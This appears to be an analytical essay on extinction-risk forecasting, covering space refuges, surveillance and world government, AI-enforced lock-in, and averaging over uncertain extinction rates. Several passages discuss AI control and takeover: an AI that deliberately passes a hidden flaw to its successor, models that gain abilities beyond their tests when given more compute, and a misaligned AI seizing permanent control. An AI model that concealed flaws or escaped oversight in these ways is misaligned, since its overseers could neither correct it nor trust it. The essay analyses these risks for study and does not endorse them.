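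Ord thinks it might not be very hard to reduce the risk to 1% per century within a few centuries. But with 100 billion independent star systems, the risk could stay that low only if each system had less than about a 1 in 10 trillion chance per century of destroying them all. He suggests that most settlements might have to lack the means to do this, perhaps because their people lived with simple technology or in virtual worlds where they could not affect anything outside. Stone would rather delay interstellar travel until people know how to prevent such disasters. In a later comment, he said that "probably" in his title meant just over 50%.

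### Living without the Earth

A space settlement would lower the risk of human extinction only if it could survive without the Earth. If a Mars base had five years of spare parts and could not make more, its people would die about five years after the last delivery. Even a base with a 10% chance of surviving alone would reduce a one-in-six risk of extinction (about 17%) only to 15%.

A settlement would count as a separate chance of survival only if it had enough people to raise new generations and could provide air, water, food and medicine indefinitely. It would also have to make replacements for every essential machine, including the machines that make the replacements. The much larger benefit of rebuilding would require spacecraft that could take people back to Earth or on to other worlds.

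Present technology is far from supporting a self-sufficient settlement in space. The International Space Station has had a crew since 2000 but relies on regular deliveries. According to an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *What's the Best Ways for Humans to Explore Space?*, no machine in space has yet gathered raw materials and used them to repair itself and grow, as living things do. The most advanced designs for self-assembling robots still start with parts made elsewhere, and electronics depend on long supply chains on Earth.

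Settlements founded for the usual reasons may not become self-sufficient either. *Security Among The Stars* predicts that curiosity, pride, profit and national rivalry will drive settlement, and argues that settlement can greatly improve security at a manageable cost if people shape it early. But a mining company or research station would usually find it cheaper to import microchips than to build a factory for them, so someone who cared about extinction would have to pay the extra cost of making them locally.

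Money spent on refuges on Earth might buy more protection than money spent on settling space. Stone notes that almost no disaster limited to one planet would leave the Earth less habitable than Mars. After an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, a well-stocked refuge on Earth would still have breathable air, water and normal gravity. Ćirković agrees that refuges and food stores on Earth could extend humanity's life, though he thinks many such measures would work better in space. Mars offers more protection if the whole Earth is lastingly contaminated, or if people in a refuge on Earth would be too easy to find.

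Ćirković also mentions that people have never seriously colonised Antarctica, which has air and plenty of ice and is within reach of ordinary ships. A sealed town there that supplied all its own needs for several decades would be good evidence that a settlement could survive alone. Until someone has done that, we should assume that a Mars base would not survive if people on Earth died out.

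## Whether institutions or advanced AI could keep the rate low

Until people can live without the Earth, they will have to lower the risk here. Most of that risk comes from technologies that people choose to build or use, so controlling those decisions well could reduce many dangers at once. The control would have to last, because people are unlikely to forget how to make a dangerous pathogen. Few human institutions have survived for a thousand years, but some researchers think that institutions run by AI could survive for millions of years.

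### Existential security and the virtues

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it would require people to escape the immediate dangers and then build lasting safeguards against future ones. Without those safeguards, the risk would fall only temporarily, which would add little to humanity's expected lifespan.

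Ord hopes that humanity will keep the rate low by maturing. According to *High risk, low reward*, he treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack. For example, a pension fund can plan 50 years ahead even if all its employees are bad with money. Humanity might likewise become patient without most people becoming any more patient.

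Thorstad first considers whether unity would lower the risk. A government that cares only about its own citizens, who make up 5% of the world's people, counts only 5% of the lives that extinction would end. A united humanity would count them all, so reducing the risk would seem twenty times as important. Thorstad treats this twentyfold increase as the best case and thinks it is far smaller than the increase needed by people who believe the present risk is very high.

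A factor of twenty is a reasonable round figure for the countries that matter most, though it is not a strict limit. China and India each have about 17% of the world's people, so their incentive would grow about sixfold. The incentive would grow about 24-fold for the United States and over 1,000-fold for Denmark.

But a twentyfold incentive may matter more than Thorstad suggests. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, replacing a single planner with 20 self-interested countries cut humanity's chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 2%. The difference was that large because growing wealth was already lowering the rate, and the countries acted too late. Without such a trend, Thorstad's doubt is reasonable, because dividing a risk of 20% per century by twenty leaves 1%, still far too high for very long survival.

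Thorstad accepts that institutions can encourage patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them. But he sees no mechanism that would lead mostly impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Ord's case may not depend on that much patience. The planner in the simulation discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year, so a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/20,000 of a life today. The planner still spends heavily on safety, because extinction would also kill people alive today. If the danger is as high as Ord thinks, self-interest is a strong reason to reduce it. The larger obstacle is that each country would like the others to pay for the reduction.

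### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, where some invention will by default devastate civilisation. He dismisses a complete halt to technology. It would require stopping inventors everywhere, and it would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He also expects little from improving people's motives.

Greater compassion would do little to reduce the risk if a new technology let individuals cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to bring civilisation down. The number might be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent disaster only if the number needed lay between the new total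 and the old one, and the chance of that is about one in twenty. Better motives would help more if only a few actors had such destructive power. For example, two nuclear states that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to fear a first strike.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeded. In Bostrom's extreme version, everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost roughly 1% of world economic output.

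Global governance would deal with dangers that come from states. An authority with enough power could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could also do this. Some dangers would require both remedies, since one country that refused to police its laboratories could cause a pandemic that killed people everywhere.

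The police would also have to keep improving if more people gained the ability to end civilisation. Suppose 1,000 people have that ability, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. Stopping 99% of attempts lowers the risk from 0.1% a year to 0.001%, which gives civilisation an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. If a million people later have the same ability and police still stop 99% of attempts, the risk rises to about 1% a year. Police would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to bring it back down to 0.001%.

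Bostrom doubts that people can wait for a clear warning before building a surveillance system. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. A dangerous discovery in biology might leave only days between publication and the first attack. One option he considers is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

### The objection from tyranny

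A government that could spot every bomb-maker could also spot every dissident. Bostrom himself uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that is ready for a future tyrant to switch on. Victims of a world government would also have nowhere to flee and no better-run country to compare it with. One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that it treated Bostrom as blind to these dangers. Bostrom does list them, but he does not weigh them or say whether the remedies are worth having.

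The risk of tyranny is a serious objection to these remedies even if they would prevent extinction. Suppose the extinction risk is 5% per century, and universal surveillance would lower it to 1% but add a 5% risk per century of permanent tyranny. The extinction risk would fall by four-fifths, but the total existential risk would rise from 5% to about 6%.

The effect on extinction alone is uncertain too. Oppression might create more people who want to destroy everything, though by Bostrom's reasoning even doubling their number would raise that part of the risk by only 5 or 10%. A world government would also reduce the number of governments able to make a fatal decision from nearly 200 to one. That would lower the risk unless the single government were much more reckless than the others would have been, which it could become without rivals or critics.

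Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. If five bodies each have a 10% chance of falling into the wrong hands during a century, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the risks are independent, but a single political movement might capture all five bodies. Requiring more bodies to agree also slows the response to real emergencies. If each body independently has a 95% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all five do is only 77%.

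More limited measures carry much less danger of tyranny. Bostrom would start by tracking key laboratory equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and protecting whistleblowers. These steps could greatly reduce the risk as long as dangerous work requires specialists and unusual machines, but they would not help against a weapon that anyone could make at home.

### The case that AI would end the danger

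AI might keep the rate low where human institutions cannot, perhaps by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. *High risk, low reward* leaves this possibility aside, but many people who expect the danger to pass are relying on something like it. Rethink Priorities quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects the future to be "short and grim" without AI, most likely because people would kill themselves with synthetic biology.

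Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, treats AI as a transition risk. Superintelligence may be impossible and so pose no danger, and if it is possible, the danger may end once people have survived its arrival. He adds that a benign superintelligence might then neutralise the other risks. Shulman makes the same case more confidently, describing AI police that would enforce a weapons ban for billions of years.

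Human police forces have never done anything of the kind. Officers retire, their successors have different values, and nobody can ask the founders of an institution what they meant. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that none of this need apply to institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, sets out how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent:

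1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put the AI in charge of the police and the armed forces, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, reload the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

Copying makes the stored original very durable. Suppose ten copies each have an independent 1% chance of damage every year, and somebody replaces the damaged ones annually. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in $10^{20}$, so at least one would almost certainly survive for a billion years. But copies, like spare planets, don't protect against a failure that affects all of them. If the original AI misunderstood its constitution, every copy shares the mistake, and the original will find nothing wrong when it inspects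 them.

Two rival countries could also use this method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Verifying this would require tools for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Forethought expects such tools to be possible in principle, but a permanent treaty could not safely depend on them until they worked.

The first version of such an order would not have to last forever. MacAskill imagines a government that can secure its power for ten years and uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government's chance of surviving each period stays at 95%, a pattern that follows Lindy's law, it has a 42% chance of lasting about a million years and a 25% chance of lasting a billion, and it is certain to fall eventually. The government can last forever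 only if its chance of failure shrinks from one period to the next. If that chance starts at 5% and halves each time, the government has a 90% chance of lasting forever.

MacAskill thinks failures would become rarer because the usual causes of upheaval would disappear. A dominant power would have no foreign rivals, its leaders might not age, and once people had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer upset the order.

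Others are less sure. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls permanent stability one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and admits that his main discussion of it was rather hand-wavy. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* doubts that present actions, other than preventing extinction, can predictably affect the world trillions of years from now.

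These doubts apply to lasting safety as much as to lasting tyranny, because both require a system of control that endures. Someone who expects every regime to collapse eventually should expect the same of a weapons ban enforced by AI. And if AI could enforce such a ban for a billion years, it might also be able to keep a dictator in power for that long.

### One transition or many

AI could in effect be a state risk rather than a transition risk, because people may have to solve alignment repeatedly. Developers keep replacing their systems, and a method that keeps one system safe may fail on a more capable one. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction and a new one arrived every two years, humanity would have a 50% chance of going extinct within about 140 years.

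Safe systems might help people make the next ones safer. If the risk halved with every generation, the total over all future generations would be only about 2%. If it fell more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of its original level and so on, the total would grow without limit, though it would take 1,000 generations to reach about 7%. AI development might also stop producing more dangerous systems as machines approached the limits of what is possible. Rethink Priorities points out that nobody knows whether technology has such limits, and that if it has none, new threats may keep appearing.

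If each generation of AI checks the next, an AI with a hidden flaw might fail to notice the same flaw in its successor, or might deliberately pass it on. A long series of approved systems would then be no safer than the first.

A recent change in AI has made new systems harder to test. In November 2026 James Tillman wrote in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. A model trained to reason in passages of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) might still do better with a billion. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task. A safety test that stopped at 100,000 tokens could miss an ability that appeared only at a billion, so a finished model can become more dangerous after its tests if someone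 runs it with more computing power.

One way to avoid repeated transitions would be to build a single safe system and forbid anyone to replace it. But an AI that enforced the same rules forever could do great harm if circumstances changed and the rules no longer suited them. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes such an AI, which people cannot correct. Letting people revise the rules would solve that problem, but it would also let a would-be tyrant try to change them. So far nobody has shown how to build an institution that would accept every good correction and refuse every bad one for a million years.

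### Several AIs, and other dangers

Rendall grants that some risk may persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. That may never happen. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, and existing governments carry on much as before.

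The world would then have several powers, each with its own advanced AI. If ten of them each had a 0.01% chance per year of causing extinction through war or an accident, the total would be 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. The danger would remain even if all ten AIs were perfectly aligned with their owners, because the owners would still have reasons to threaten one another. Treaties enforced by AI could remove much of this danger, but only if no country could hide a laboratory or an army from the inspectors.

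MacAskill also describes a stable balance in which defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone else. This would prevent many wars, but it would also make it very hard to stop a country from running an experiment that endangered everyone.

AI would have to deal with engineered pathogens too. Rethink Priorities suggests that biological defence might keep up with attack, so that a release would do limited harm. Otherwise, AI would have to stop people from making the weapons, which might require more surveillance than the public would tolerate. Bostrom's policing would still be needed in that case, and AI would make it cheaper and more effective, which would strengthen the objection from tyranny.

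Developers may also have to make their AI systems less capable to keep them safe, which would make the systems less useful against other risks. Even a well-behaved AI could add to the danger by speeding up research. If it helped people discover in ten years what would otherwise have taken 500, they would have far less time to prepare for any dangerous inventions among those discoveries. But faster research, like faster economic growth, could still lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

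Thorstad found the other arguments for a fall in risk inconclusive. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he adds that the time of perils hypothesis was not very plausible to begin with. There is little evidence for the steps from aligned AI to lasting safety, since each depends on machines that nobody has built.

### Safe is not the same as good

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, points out that a permanent global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it had almost no risk of extinction. The table separates extinction risk from existential catastrophe for some of the worlds that advanced AI might produce.

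| World after advanced AI | Later extinction rate | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI enforces good rules that people can still correct | Could be very low | No |
| AI keeps a tyranny in power forever | Could be very low | Yes |
| Several powers bind their AIs to treaties they can verify | Low while the treaties hold | Not in itself |
| Several powers compete without such treaties | Likely to stay high | Not yet |
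| A misaligned AI takes permanent control but lets people live | Depends on the AI's goals | Yes |
| AI stays a useful tool and changes little else | Much as it would be without AI | Not yet |

The tyranny in the second row could be worse than any in history. Forethought asks what would have happened if Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the next generation might not need surveillance, because everyone would be born loyal. MacAskill adds that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic.

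Decent leaders could also do lasting damage. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. People today probably have moral blind spots too, and may be unable to identify them.

A more modest plan would make only the ban on ending humanity permanent and leave everything else open. This would be enough for Bostrom's argument, which calls for institutions that reliably prevent mass destruction but doesn't need them to settle other disputes. MacAskill warns, however, that committing to a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in. An AI that could stop every secret weapons project in the world could also stop almost anything else, so the limits on its use would have to be as durable as the ban.

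In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, MacAskill and Assadi argue that people can influence what becomes permanent, when, and whether anything does. Delay is dangerous if the extinction rate is high in the meantime. Waiting 50 years to choose better rules would carry about a 9% risk of extinction at a rate of one in six per century, but only 0.5% at a rate of 1% per century. The case for settling things quickly therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the present is.

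### Evidence that AI risk is one-time or recurring

Developers could measure how often each new generation of AI behaves dangerously, using tests that the systems have not seen. A failure rate that fell by a constant fraction each time would be good evidence that the danger is temporary. A rate that stayed level, or jumped whenever systems gained new abilities, would suggest that people must solve alignment repeatedly. The tests would have to account for Tillman's point about computing power. If a model stops improving at 20 times the most computing power it used on a task in training, testers can check it up to that level, but they probably can't if it keeps improving up to a million times.

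Researchers could also plant a flaw in a powerful system and see whether a weaker, trusted one finds it. If the weaker system kept finding such flaws as the gap between the two grew, each generation could supervise the next. In a related experiment, researchers could use a flawed AI to help train its successor and check whether the flaw carried over.

Whether competition between AI developers persists is easier to observe. If the leading developer's advantage kept growing, a single dominant system would become more likely, and the risk of tyranny would rise. If rivals kept catching up within months, safety would depend on treaties. To test whether treaties would work, governments could hold exercises in which one team hides an AI system and another tries to find it.

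Lasting stability is much harder to test. Researchers could give 1,000 copies of an AI a simple set of rules to enforce, then spend ten years updating the copies and trying to corrupt them. If none failed, the method used to bound the natural extinction rate would give a ceiling of about 1 in 4,300 a year on the failure rate, at a relative likelihood of one in ten. That ceiling would cover only failures that strike the copies independently. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a failure rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year, so the experiment could quickly expose unreliable AI institutions but could not establish that any were reliable enough.

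## How uncertainty about the rate changes the odds of long survival

Nobody knows whether humanity will reach a lasting safe state, so a forecaster has to allow for both high and low extinction rates. The correct way to combine them is to work out the chance of survival at each rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first and working out the chance of survival at that average gives a very different and incorrect answer.

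### Two ways of averaging

Take two cases and give them even odds. In the dangerous case, the risk is one in six per century forever, treating Ord's figure as if it were all extinction. In the safe case, it is 1 in 870,000 a year from now on, the lowest of the ceilings on the natural rate. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 83 million in the dangerous case and 98.9% in the safe one. The overall chance is half of each, added together:

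$$0.5 \times 0.000000012 + 0.5 \times 0.989 \approx 0.49$$

Averaging the rates before calculating the chance of survival gives a rate of about 0.09% a year, and at that constant rate the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 9,000. This answer is wrong because the forecaster has already ruled out the average rate as the true one.

If the safe case has only a 5% probability, the chance of survival is about 5%, while averaging the rates would give 1 in 33 million. Humanity has almost no chance of surviving such a long period in the dangerous case, so the overall chance of survival is nearly equal to the probability that the safe case is true.

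### A fall that neither case contains

The extinction rate is constant in both cases, but a forecaster should expect a lower rate for a distant year than for next year. If there were 1,000 dangerous planets and 1,000 safe ones, about 162 of the dangerous planets and 999 of the safe ones would still have people after 1,000 years. Anyone alive then would probably be on a safe planet, even though the risk on each planet had stayed the same.

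The effective rate is the average over the cases still in play, assuming that humanity has survived until then. If case *j* has probability $p_j$, rate $\delta_j$ and survival chance $S_j(t)$, the effective rate is

$$R(t) = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,S_j(t)\,\delta_j}{\sum_j p_j\,S_j(t)}$$

| Years from now | Effective rate per year, even odds | Chance of surviving until then | Effective rate per year, 5% on the safe case | Chance of surviving until then |
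|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,100 | 100% | 1 in 580 | 100% |
| 500 | 1 in 1,900 | 70% | 1 in 620 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 58% | 1 in 730 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 51% | 1 in 1,700 | 7.5% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 740,000 | 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 49% | 1 in 870,000 | 4.9% |

The mathematics comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on how much weight to give costs and benefits centuries away, such as those of climate change, when future interest rates are unknown. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that one should average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar at each rate) instead of the rates themselves. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a million dollars due in 200 years is worth about $68,000 today. Discounting at the 3% average would give only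 $2,500.

Weitzman also found that, for constant rates, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, weighted by how probable each still is. The fall is therefore fastest when the forecaster is most uncertain which case is true, and it stops once only one case is left. If the safe case starts with a 5% probability, the fall is fastest about 1,600 years from now, which is why the effective rate in the table barely changes for the first few centuries.

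The governments of the United Kingdom and France have used this reasoning and now discount the distant future at declining rates, an approach that Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace to Weitzman.

### A whole range of rates

In reality, many extinction rates are possible, and a result from the study of impatience shows how this affects the odds of long survival. A promised reward may never arrive, so it makes sense to value it less the longer the wait. If the risk of losing it at each moment is known and constant, its value should fall exponentially. But Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, noted that people in experiments behave as if that risk fell as the wait went on.

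Uncertainty about a constant danger can produce exactly this behaviour. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's formula, in which one weights each possible rate by its probability. Suppose that low rates are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean *k*. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

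If the rate is uncertain and *k* is the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, humanity has a 9% chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with a 1 in 22,000 chance if the rate is known to be 0.1%. With the uncertain rate, the effective annual risk falls from 1 in 1,000 at the start to 1 in 11,000 after 10,000 years.

The chance of survival still shrinks towards zero in the long run, to about one in a million after a billion years, because every rate in the range is above zero. Even with uncertainty about the rate, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if at least one of the possibilities includes that chance.

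### Against constant-rate forecasts

Shulman used Weitzman's result to criticise forecasts that extend a high rate over thousands of years. He pointed out that doubt about whether humanity will reach safety lowers its chance of survival by the same factor however many centuries pass.

He added that holding the opposing view requires more than 99% confidence that no such state will arrive. Ord's figure requires far more confidence. Anyone who gives humanity a one in 83 million chance of lasting 10,000 years must give the safe case a probability well below one in 83 million, because even a probability that small would double humanity's chance of lasting that long.

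In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall makes a related point by comparing the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year with a lower estimate from Ng (2016). In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, Ng argued that people should discount future wellbeing only for the chance that it never comes about, and put that rate at 0.01% a year or less. Rendall notes that someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should settle on a rate much closer to Ng's. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A constant rate of 0.017% would give the same chance, whereas the simple average of 0.055% would give only 0.4%.

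All of this assumes that the unknown rate stays constant. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research organisation Resources for the Future, found that distant benefits deserve a lower discount rate when the rate is both uncertain and persistent. Similarly, uncertainty about the extinction rate raises the odds of long survival more when the rate persists. If a coin toss at the start of every century decided whether that century was dangerous or safe, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 6,000, compared with 49% if the rate never changed. With a toss every 1,000 years, it would be 0.4%.

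Some of the uncertainty about extinction is lasting. Whether superintelligence is possible is a fixed fact that people have yet to discover, and Rendall quotes Talbot Page's remark that with such a danger "there is only one 'trial'". Other uncertainty is more like the repeated coin toss. Reckless leaders may succeed careful ones, and a new weapon may defeat an existing defence. Weitzman allowed for low rates that last a very long time but eventually end. In that case, his result holds for distant centuries but not for more distant millennia.

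### The Lindy effect and young dangers

Under Sozou's formula, humanity's median remaining lifespan at any date is the time it has already survived plus 1/*k* years, so it grows by one year for each year humanity survives. This is a form of Lindy's law, or the Lindy effect, by which a book that has been in print for 50 years will probably outlast one that came out last month.

The effect can arise in two ways. Some things get tougher as they age, as a young tree does when its roots deepen. In other cases, a group starts with strong and weak members, and the weak ones disappear first, so the old ones are mostly strong. Books are an example of this second case, since age itself doesn't make a book last longer. Sozou's formula also works in the second way, so the lengthening expected lifespan reflects what forecasters have learned about the rate.

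Among fossil mammals, older genera were mostly no less likely to die out than younger ones, since the data that Žliobaitė analysed fit a constant extinction rate best. If the genera within an order had differed greatly in their rates, the fragile ones would have died out early and left survivors with lower rates. Van Valen explained the constant rate by proposing that a species' rivals keep evolving too, so that "no species can ever win". Human inventions could likewise keep the risk from falling, by creating a new danger whenever people have dealt with an old one.

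For humanity, the answer also depends on when the counting starts. If every constant rate seemed equally likely at first, then after *T* years of survival the chance of lasting another *t* years is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

If all extinction rates are initially treated as equally likely, the 200,000 years since the origin of *Homo sapiens* imply a 95% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Counting only the 81 years since 1945 lowers that chance to 0.8% and implies a 55% chance of extinction within a century. Almost everyone believes the risk is far lower than this second result. The result is so high because the initial assumption gives very high rates too much weight, and 81 years is too short to correct this.

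Humanity's long record of survival can't make up for the missing evidence, because nearly all of it predates the new dangers. It is still relevant where a new danger resembles an old one. Humans have lived through sudden cold and failed harvests, which is some evidence that a few would survive a nuclear winter. But they have never faced an opponent that could plan against them, so the record provides no similar evidence that they would survive a hostile AI.

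Survival since 1945 justifies only a small part of the fall shown in the table so far. Someone who thought in 1945 that the dangerous and safe cases were equally likely should by now have lowered the probability of the dangerous one from 50% to about 46%.

### Tarsney's calculation

The philosopher Christian Tarsney found that uncertainty about the rate has a much larger effect on how much good people can expect to do by preventing extinction than on the chance of survival. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), he tests the view that people should choose what to do now mainly by its effects on the far future. He credits spending $1 million on public health work in poor countries with 10,000 years of healthy life. He compares this with spending the same amount on research to reduce existential risk, which he very cautiously assumes would raise humanity's chance of surviving the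 next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion.

Even if the research did save humanity, a later event might end the benefit. Another catastrophe could end civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney combines all such events into one rate, *r*, which applies from 1,000 years from now. The probability that the research still makes a difference *t* years after that point is $e^{-rt}$. This rate is broader than the extinction rate because it includes replacements for humanity.

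If people eventually settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the research is better than the health work when *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If they never leave the Solar System, *r* has to be below about 1 in 83 million. Tarsney does not choose a value for *r*, because plausible values span many orders of magnitude.

Instead, he asks how little confidence in the favourable cases would be enough to make the research more valuable than the health work. He gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if settlement happens, gives a rate of one in a million a year or less another 1 in 1,000 chance, for a combined chance of one in a million. For the remaining cases he makes unfavourable assumptions, including a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The research is still at least 47 times as valuable as the health work. If people were certain to stay in the Solar System and face that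 rate, the research would be worth about 1/80,000 as much.

Tarsney also points out that uncertainty about a constant *r* makes it behave as though it fell over time, for the same reason as in the planet example. A hypothesis with a one-in-a-million probability can add at most one in a million to humanity's chance of survival, but it determines the result of his comparison because the number of people at stake grows with the number of settled stars.

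He is uneasy about this because, on some views of the future, nearly all the advantage of the research depends on a combination of events with a probability of around 1 in $10^{18}$ or less, and many people think it is fanatical to base decisions on such tiny chances. Someone who thinks that $1 million buys much more safety, and that space settlement and a low *r* are each more likely than not, can reach the same conclusion without relying on chances nearly that small.

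### Thorstad's replies

Thorstad accepts that, under many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a short dangerous period followed by extreme safety can give risk reduction astronomical value. One of his replies is that no single objection has to defeat the case for the far future. If somebody thinks that the best work on the far future is $10^{15}$ times as valuable as the best work on the present, a one-in-100,000 chance of lasting safety reduces that advantage to $10^{10}$. Doubts about the underlying ethics and the possibility that the future will be bad might reduce it further, and enough doubts together could eliminate it.

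This is a fair reply to arguments about value, but it has no bearing on how long humanity will last. A person can reject every calculation that multiplies tiny probabilities by huge populations and still think humanity has a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Thorstad also says that it matters whether safety would be permanent, because dangerous periods might keep returning. If one century in ten carried a one-in-six risk and the others carried none, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about 1 chance in $10^{79}$ of lasting a million. A forecaster who assigns a 5% probability to safety therefore has to say how much of that 5% is for permanent safety.

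The odds also depend on when the safe period starts. The safe case in the opening example begins today, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that human activity has already raised the rate. In a more believable version, the risk stays at one in six per century for five more centuries, then drops to 1 in 870,000 a year. The two cases carry the same risk during those centuries, so surviving them gives no evidence about which is true, and the effective rate does not fall. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 20% instead of 49% if the two cases are equally likely, and 2% if the safe case has a 5% probability.

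Uncertainty about the rate raises the value of reducing risk, however, only if the forecaster allows for a dangerous period followed by a safer one. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at any constant rate. Averaging over constant rates therefore leaves the value unchanged, even though it improves the odds of long survival. If the forecaster instead gives a 5% chance to five dangerous centuries followed by the low rate, the value rises to about 3.6 centuries. At a one-in-a-million chance, the same future would add less than 0.1% to the original tenth of a century. Very small probabilities matter only if the safe future is far longer or far more populous than in this example.

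Thorstad's remaining reply is that risk would have to rise, drop to almost nothing and stay there, which is an unusual path for any quantity. Without a positive argument for that path, he would give it a starting probability of less than one in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion.

Thorstad's starting probability seems much too low for the periods considered here. Humanity has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years if the extinction rate averages about 1 in 14,000 a year, and our ancestors almost certainly lived with a rate no higher than that for 200,000 years. Returning to that level would be a large change but not a far-fetched one. His low probability is easier to defend for safety that lasts a billion years.

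He has a stronger case when he asks for reasons. When a reader asked Rendall why he gave lasting safety a 5 or 10% chance and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called it a subjective judgment and said he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. Over 10,000 years, choosing 5% instead of 0.5% raises the chance of survival tenfold. Forecasters cannot choose between these figures by averaging. They need evidence about the defences, institutions and machines that would have to keep people safe.
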